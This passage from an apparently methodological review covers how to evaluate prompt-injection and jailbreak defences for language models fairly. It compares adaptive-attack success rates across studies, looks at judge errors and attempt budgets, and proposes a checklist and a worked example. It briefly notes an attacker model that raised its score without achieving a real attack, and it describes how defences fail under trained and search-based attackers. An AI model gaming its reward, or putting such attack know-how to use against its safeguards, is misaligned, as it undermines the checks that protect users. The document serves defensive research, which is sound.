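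PIGuard also ranks differently in the two adaptive studies. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest attack success rate of the added defences on Gemini and Llama, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed on Gemini. In He and colleagues' tests, it changed the completion rate by only two or three percentage points. The rankings may differ because the detector apparently blocked far more in Nasr and colleagues' harness, where its settings or the text it received may have been different. Two teams can therefore test the same named defence with adaptive attacks and still get different results.

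Success rates in the study by He and colleagues were much lower than those Nasr and colleagues found. He and colleagues averaged over six attacks, while an attacker would use whichever worked best. The small models they tested may also fail to complete an attacker's task even when the attack gets them to attempt it. One of the six attacks used Nasr and colleagues' default search settings, yet it succeeded in only 57.5% of cases on undefended Qwen.

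Other teams have confirmed some of the failures by different methods. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used AI coding assistants to attack DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT, and raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. For Circuit Breakers, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a separate study that reached an attack success rate of 100% with only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

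### How much the attacker matters

Several groups have now tested MetaSecAlign, so its results show how much an adaptive ASR can depend on the attacker. *PISmith* (2026) presents an attacker model of the same name, trained by reinforcement learning. *SecOPD* (2026) and *SecPO* (2026) propose new training defences and compare them with MetaSecAlign. The studies used different sets of tasks, and Nasr and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model, far larger than most of the others.

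| Study | Attack on MetaSecAlign | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Automated search, up to 800 queries | 96% |
| *PISmith* | Three search attacks, one scored attempt | 11–21% |
| *PISmith* | Trained attacker, one scored attempt | 87% |
| *PISmith* | Trained attacker, ten scored attempts | 100% |
| He and colleagues | Average of six attacks, two models | 5.0% and 12.5% |
| *SecOPD* | Static attacks | 28.9% |
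| *SecOPD* | Basic adaptive attack | 5.5% |
| *SecOPD* | Trained PISmith attacker | 94.0% |
| *SecPO* | Two search attacks, 800 queries | 85% and 89% |

One of the search attacks, TAP, had an ASR of 11% in *PISmith* and 85% in *SecPO*. The much larger attack budget in *SecPO* probably explains a good part of the difference, although the tasks also differed.

In *SecOPD*, the basic adaptive attack succeeded 5.5% of the time, less often than the static attacks, while a trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time. An adaptive attack is therefore not necessarily a strong one, and a defence paper could have used the 5.5% as proof of robustness to adaptive attacks.

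In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker while keeping the scenarios and the search program fixed. They used 100 scenarios and Gemini models without any added defence. Three weaker Gemini models never succeeded in attacking Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. When Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full budget of 320.

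Argon's success rate also depended on whether it could add to its record of successes. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 66% of scenarios with a fixed record of earlier successes, and in 95% when it started with no record but added each success as it went along. An evaluator who tests several defences in turn could therefore test the later ones against an attacker that has recorded more successes.

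### Worst-case tests or a common fixed test

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand whatever an attacker tries, so a fixed set of attacks cannot support a claim of robustness. They add that their own automated attacks should not become a target for future defences, since resisting those attacks would not prove robustness.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) argues that comparing defences is meaningless if one faces a stronger attack than another, so it gives every defence the same tasks and the same planted instructions. Anyone can easily rerun this fixed test, including on future models, but it leaves out adaptive attacks that unfold over several turns.

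A fixed test is useful for finding weak defences, because a defence that fails it would also fail against an adaptive attacker, who could use the same prompts. But He and colleagues' results give little reason to trust a fixed test for choosing between defences that pass. Evidence from adaptive attacks should therefore count for more in a state-of-the-art claim, even though it is harder to compare.

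### Why adaptive results are hard to repeat

The results of a human competition depend on who enters, and the same people would bring what they had learned to a second round. Automated attacks also depend on skill, because someone has to decide how to score near misses and when to stop tuning. Outsiders cannot obtain the attacker model used in Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, a closed model without safety training. While attacking StruQ, this model learned to raise its score in a way that was not evidence of a successful attack, so the scoring rule also needed human judgement.

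Kurakin and colleagues report that researchers can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attackers when a new model appears, because most teams withhold the code or the attacker model for fear of misuse. The only open, reproducible attacker they found, Prompt Siren, succeeded in two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's filters, which outsiders cannot inspect. Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker succeeded in six within 25 queries. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.15, so this experiment alone does not establish that the new attacker is stronger.

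A successful attack is much easier to check than to rediscover. If the researchers share the prompt with a trusted evaluator, and the model and defence are still available, the evaluator can replay the attack without repeating the search. A failed attack produces no such prompt, so readers need the attacker's code, budget and results against other defences to judge whether the defence resisted a serious attempt. Secrecy is therefore a greater problem for claims that a defence held than for claims that it broke.

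### What equal effort could mean

The simplest rule is to give the attacker the same number of queries against every defence. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) does this for SkillSonar, a guard that checks an AI agent while it runs. The paper first builds attacks against the unguarded agent, then repeats the process against the guarded agent with the same settings, sample budget and three rounds of refinement. The attack success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy attacks, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on the integrity of the agent's specifications.

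This design separates the guard's effect from the attacker's effort better than replaying old prompts would. Three rounds may still be too few to find the guard's weaknesses. Equal budgets can also be unfair if a defence disrupts one search method without removing the vulnerability, as many image defences did.

Another approach is to train a new attacker for each defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this in its adaptive tests, using the same training method and benchmark throughout. Each attacker can then learn the weaknesses of its target defence, but training takes far more compute than running an already trained attacker, and the training method may suit some defences better than others.

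Evaluators could also keep attacking each defence until more effort stops helping. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so stopping at 800 probably didn't favour any defence. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Argon, the number of successes more than doubled between 150 and 320 queries, so comparing defences at either point would have been premature.

To compare defences fairly, evaluators need to attack each one with the same minimum budget, the same access to information about the defence and a similar amount of expert time. Beyond that minimum, they should be free to change their method. Measuring the attack success rate at several budgets would show whether a defence blocks attacks or only slows them down.

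### Replies from defence authors

None of the teams behind the 12 defences appears to have published a detailed reply. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) describes an image-classification defence whose developers responded to his attack by adding a component, which he then broke by changing one line of code.

One could reasonably object to the threat model used against the 12 defences. Against the filters, Nasr and colleagues' search received the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide, and was allowed up to 800 attempts, which such a service might not permit.

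These objections only partly explain the result. The search reached an ASR of 76% against MELON without a description of the defence, and people succeeded with limited feedback. Half of the successful searches against PIGuard on Gemini took 46 queries or fewer. A strict limit on attempts would stop many of these attacks, but the operator would then be relying on the limit as well as the filter.

### Defences that held up better

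Some defences published in 2026 have done better against adaptive attacks. *SecOPD* reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.0% for its defence against a PISmith attacker trained separately on it. *SecPO* reports an ASR of about 12% against two search attacks with 800 queries, and almost no change in the model's usefulness. RETA, a defence by He and colleagues, had an ASR of 7.5% or less under each of their six attacks.

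These are large improvements on MetaSecAlign under the same attacks in the same papers. But all three defences work by training, and only their own developers have reported adaptive results so far. MetaSecAlign also looked strong until other teams attacked it, so an independent test would be more informative than another low figure from the same team.

The evidence for inference-time defences is more limited. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

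This result is encouraging, but the task is narrow. A program can look for a known secret more easily than it can recognise every harmful answer or unwanted action. The 15,000 attacks also came from one attacker that adapted as it went, so they are not independent tests.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a defence that works outside the model, apparently Progent, which restricts what an agent may do. The attack success rate fell from 4.2% with the original attack to 2.6% with the adaptive one. The paper describes its results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and gives a sample size of three. An attacker who adapts well should never do worse, since the old prompts remain available. The fall may be due to chance, or the adaptive attack may have been too weak to test the defence properly.

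## Checks that a fair comparison should include

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) makes sense only if both estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and each measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They draw a parallel with medicine, where it would not make sense to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

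### When two attack success rates are comparable

The quantity behind an ASR depends on the threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues define as

$$\mathcal M=(s,\ \mathcal D,\ \mathcal C).$$

Here $s$ is the true criterion for success, which returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of harmful requests that the researchers care about, and $\mathcal C$ covers the attacker's constraints, resources and information. For a defence $d$ and an attempt budget of $k$, the attack success probability is then

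$$\alpha_d=\Pr_{G\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}s(R^{d}_{j},G)=1\Big],$$

where $R^{d}_{j}$ is the defended model's response to attempt $j$ on request $G$. Researchers cannot observe $s$ or $\mathcal D$ directly, so they use a judge and a set of test requests instead. The ASR is their estimate of $\alpha_d$. The simplest way to make two defences comparable is to use the same $s$, $\mathcal D$, $\mathcal C$ and $k$ for both, with requests and a judge that give accurate estimates for each.

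They discuss a failed comparison involving Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies how a model samples its responses. In 2023 its developers, Huang, Gupta and colleagues, reported an ASR of 89% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective. But Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, while GCG drew one. The 89% is therefore roughly an estimate of the probability above with $k=392$, while the 31% is an estimate with $k=1$.

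Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would score 392 of the 500 prompts GCG produces during its search. They also reran Generation Exploitation and found that the attack success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under almost all the sampling settings, so most of the attack's apparent strength came from the number of attempts.

Measurement can fail even when the two quantities match. In another of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each, but the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. Two defences that change a model's style in different ways could produce the same kind of false difference in ASR.

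Test requests can also be wrongly labelled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that a 2024 evaluation, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, had labelled harmful. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A defence that blocked all ten would get a better score while preventing little harm.

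Researchers can use different procedures for the two systems, as long as they measure the same thing. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, they would need one definition but different tests in English and French. The same reasoning supports adaptive attacks, which use different prompts against each defence but can still estimate how often an attacker with the same resources would succeed.

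### Grading the evidence for a baseline defence

These conditions are easiest to meet when researchers can run both defences, but Chu and colleagues found accessible code for fewer than half of the papers they surveyed. Under the NeurIPS checklist (reproduced in *DACE*, a 2026 paper on safety training), reviewers should not reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. Researchers will therefore keep comparing their defences with others they cannot properly run, and readers need to know how good the evidence about each of those defences is.

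| Evidence about the rival | Claim it can support | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Official code that reproduces the published figure in its original setting | The new defence beats the published method in that setting | The result may not hold on other models |
| Official code ported to a new model | The new defence beats this port on this model | The rival's developers might have chosen better settings or trained better components |
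| Reimplementation checked against published figures | The new defence beats a version that performs about as reported | Errors may cancel out in the original setting but not elsewhere |
| Unchecked reimplementation | The new defence beats one team's version of the idea | A mistake may have weakened the rival |
| Figure quoted from a paper | No ranking, unless the model, requests, attack, budget and judge all match | Any of these may explain the difference |
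| Closed product | The new defence beats the service as it behaved on the test dates | The provider may have changed it since |

The first five rows are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest. A closed product is harder to place because testing it provides little evidence about the method inside. But for someone deciding whether to buy the product, that test may be more useful than a perfect rerun of a research method.

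An unchecked reimplementation of an old defence can be enough to disprove a claim that a new defence is state of the art. If the reimplementation stops more attacks and causes no more problems for ordinary users, it is the better defence, even if it isn't faithful to the original.

Recent papers disclose this information in very little space. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports running every outside rival with its official artifacts and calibration procedure, and lists the main settings. One of these settings concerns DRIFT, a rival that asks a language model to approve each of an agent's actions. If the model's answer is unreadable, the code lets the action go ahead; the stated reason is to avoid blocking far too much. This choice would raise DRIFT's ASR if unreadable answers were common, so readers would need to know how often they occurred.

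*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) evaluates 15 defences and gives the source or main settings of each in a table. For instance, Luo and Han ran ICD with ten examples of refusals, while its developers use one or two. That may make their version stronger or weaker, but readers can see from the table that it differs from the original configuration.

Authors who cannot run a rival defence should say so and explain what they tried. They can still quote its published figure if they keep it out of the ranking and give the model, attack, judge and date beside it. If the rival's original model is still available, they can also test the new defence in the rival's published setting. They should test the undefended model first, which requires no code from the rival's developers. If its attack success rate differs greatly from the published one, the set-ups do not match, and comparing the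 defended figures would be pointless.

### The checks in working order

1. State the threat model and what counts as success, because a defence that stops one kind of attacker may not stop another.
2. Record the exact model version, numerical precision, system prompt and chat template, because each can change the ASR without any change in the defence.
3. Give the commit (the identifier of one saved version of the code) for every defence, attack and harness, because repositories change after publication.
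4. Reproduce each rival's published figure before moving it to a new model, because otherwise a bad port looks the same as a bad defence.
5. Try the same number of settings for every defence, on requests kept separate from the test, because tuning only the new defence can create its lead.
6. Run the undefended model several times, and send it the plain requests as often as the attack may try, because noise and repetition can both look like effects.
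7. Give the attack the same attempt budget against every defence, because extra attempts can raise the ASR but never lower it.
8. Adapt the attacks to every defence, including the rivals, because a fixed attack may happen to miss one defence's weakness and hit another's.
9. Measure over-refusal, answer quality, delay and computing cost, because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.
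10. Have people check the judge on each defence's own outputs, because its error rates may differ between defences.
11. Report confidence intervals and a paired test, because a lead of a few points may be due to chance.
12. Release the prompts, responses and verdicts, or keep them for approved reviewers, because a table of percentages cannot be rescored.
13. Give the date on which the search for rivals closed, because readers can then tell an omission from a defence that appeared too late.

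### Carrying out the checks

Luo and Han again provide a useful example of reporting model versions. They list dated versions for four of their six commercial models, but only general names for the two Gemini models. They also explain that they left out the safety prompt once recommended for Llama 2 because the model's provider later removed it. Such a note is worth including because it takes only one line and a system prompt can change the ASR by tens of points, as the earlier GCG experiments showed.

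Their results also show why researchers should repeat the plain requests. On undefended Vicuna-7B, 100 harmful requests with no attack had an ASR of 58% with five attempts, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. The four attacks that used a language model to write prompts had up to 80 attempts each, and all did worse than repetition, with ASRs between 70% and 91%. Repetition mattered much less on GPT-4o, where the plain requests succeeded 7% of the time with five attempts and 11% with 80.

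Some of those successes may be false positives from the judge. A similar doubt applies to an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. They sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times at a very high temperature, which makes responses more random, and measured an ASR of 83%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested repeated requests on this model. They measured an ASR of 80% with a classifier from the same source as Chouldechova and colleagues' judge, but 50% with a language-model judge. Repetition clearly matters, but the measured size of its effect depends on the judge.

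The same number of responses can take different amounts of effort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend separately counting calls to the target model, calls that write prompts and calls to the judge, and recording failed calls and retries. Luo and Han set one budget for each group of attacks, from five to 80 attempts, which keeps the comparison even because every defence faces the same budgets. However, none of their five fairness rules requires adapting the attacks to each defence, so their results are weaker evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker.

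Over-refusal tests usually contain ordinary harmless requests, so they can miss a defence that rejects anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The test should also include harmless requests written in the style of the attacks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models on 264 harmful requests, first plain and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7% overall, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, possibly because they had learned to reject anything resembling a jailbreak. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) treats over-refusal, lost performance and the cost of running a defence as separate side effects, and publishing all three figures lets operators weigh them.

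*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) makes it easier to choose a good judge by comparing six of them with human labels on two datasets. JADES did best overall, and StrongREJECT and HarmBench also agreed well with people. But a judge that does well on average can still favour one defence. Beyer and colleagues scored more than five million responses with the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges and found that the two differed by up to 25% on particular attacks and 24% on particular models. The people who check a judge should therefore see responses from every defence, preferably without knowing which defence produced them.

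Publishing all the outputs may be unsafe, but researchers can release a cleaned version or restrict access. *DACE* provides its evaluation scripts and a cleaned archive of attacks, and anyone who wants the uncleaned version must agree not to misuse it. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts but keep the responses, scoring records and human labels for approved auditors. They also decline to publish each model's results by type of harm, because they cannot yet give margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. Defence papers could likewise omit a detailed table when it would suggest more precision than the data allow.

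### An invented comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A laboratory tests its new defence, N, on a recent open model with a fixed set of 100 attack prompts, and four succeed. The best-known rival defence, R, has no public code, but its 2024 paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on an older model, also from 100 requests.

The figures for R and N come from different models, so they estimate different quantities and don't show that R is twice as good as N. Even under identical conditions, the difference between 4 and 2 successes in 100 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41 in an unpaired test).

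The laboratory therefore writes its own version of R and runs both defences on both models. On the new model, it also adapts an attack to each defence, with 20 attempts per request. People check every response the judge flags and a sample of the others.

| Test | Undefended model | N | R, reimplemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, R's original test | 84 of 100 (published: 86) | 3 of 100 | 5 of 100 (published: 2) |
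| New model, fixed prompts | 38 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| New model, adapted attacks | 61 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| New model, harmless requests refused | 6 of 250 | 21 of 250 | 9 of 250 |

The undefended result on the older model is close to the published one, so the laboratory seems to have matched R's original test fairly well. Its version of R let through five attacks, while the original let through two. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.25), but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +8 percentage points, so the reimplementation might be considerably weaker than the original.

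With fixed prompts on the new model, N appears to outperform R. Only one request gets past N but not R, while eight get past R but not N, and a paired test gives p = 0.04. If the laboratory stopped here, it could publish a statistically significant improvement over a rival that it had rebuilt.

The adapted attacks remove most of that lead. Five requests get past only N and ten get past only R (p = 0.30). N also refuses 8.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% for R (p = 0.02, unpaired). If the original R is stronger than the reimplementation, N's remaining lead may not exist.

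The laboratory can still claim that, against these adapted attacks, N lowered the new model's ASR from 61% to 19%, a reduction of 42 points (95% CI 30 to 54), and raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 8.4%. When the laboratory sent each plain request to the undefended model 20 times, only nine succeeded, so repetition alone does not explain the 61%.

The paper cannot claim that N beats R or is state of the art. Nobody can conclude from the two original figures, 4% and 2%, that R is better either. The paper should report the rebuilt R as a checked reimplementation and mention the published 2% separately.

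### A reduced set for a small laboratory

Six of the 13 checks cost little beyond careful record-keeping and some arithmetic: the threat model, the model version, the code commit, the uncertainty, the saved outputs and the closing date. No laboratory is too small for these. For the others, a small team could do the following:

- Use one open model on which the attacks often succeed without a defence.
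- Compare the new defence with two rivals that have official code, one simple and one strong, and reproduce one published figure for each.
- Try the same small number of settings, such as five, for all three defences.
- Use all 100 requests of a public benchmark instead of choosing a subset.
- Adapt two different kinds of attack to each defence, with 20 attempts per request, and repeat the plain requests 20 times on the undefended model.
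- Run 250 harmless requests through every defence and record the delay.
- Read every response that the judge counts as a success, and a sample of the rest.

The attacks need to suit the model. Fang and colleagues recommend testing defences with a small but diverse set of attacks, because an attack's success depends heavily on the model. In Luo and Han's results, prompts from the Adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests with Llama-2-7B and 100% with Llama-3.1-8B, while prompts from the DSN attack succeeded on 97% and 30%, respectively. Testing only Adaptive on Llama-2-7B would therefore leave a defence almost no successful attacks to stop.

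This reduced test needs about 19,000 responses from the target model, not counting tuning and reproduction. A study with five models, four attacks, seven defences and 430 requests would need about 1.4 million at the same attempt budget.

The saving limits what the team can claim. With 100 requests, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack success rate of 5% from one of about 17%, but will usually miss smaller gaps. The team could show that its defence works on one model, and perhaps that it clearly beats a weak rival, but it could not rank several strong defences or claim that its own is state of the art.

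### Does the full list cost too much?

Authors can reasonably object that few groups have the resources to run the full list of checks. Luo and Han used about 2,200 hours of GPU time even without adapting the attacks to each defence. Expert time may be even scarcer than computing power, because someone has to study each rival defence closely enough to attack it well. If conferences required all 13 checks from every paper, small groups might stop publishing promising ideas.

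Beyer and colleagues make a related case for small experiments. They cite research in which 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. They also cite an attack study that needed only 50 requests to show very high success rates. Careful selection helps less when two defences seldom fail, because a sample of 100 will contain only a handful of failures however it is chosen. The MMLU result is also about a model's knowledge and may not apply to attacks.

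Skipping these checks also shifts work to other teams. As Beyer and colleagues point out, a team that tests its defence on its own selection of requests saves computing time, but every later team then has to rerun the older defences to make a fair comparison. If five groups each spend a week rebuilding the same defence, together they spend more time than its developers would have needed to release the code and outputs.

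The best answer to the objection is to let a paper's claim determine which checks it needs. A paper that introduces an idea and shows that it helps one undefended model needs only the reduced set, and reviewers should accept it on that basis. The more demanding checks, such as adapting attacks to every strong rival, become necessary when a paper claims that its defence is better than all the others. Authors who lack the resources for those checks can still publish their defence without that claim.
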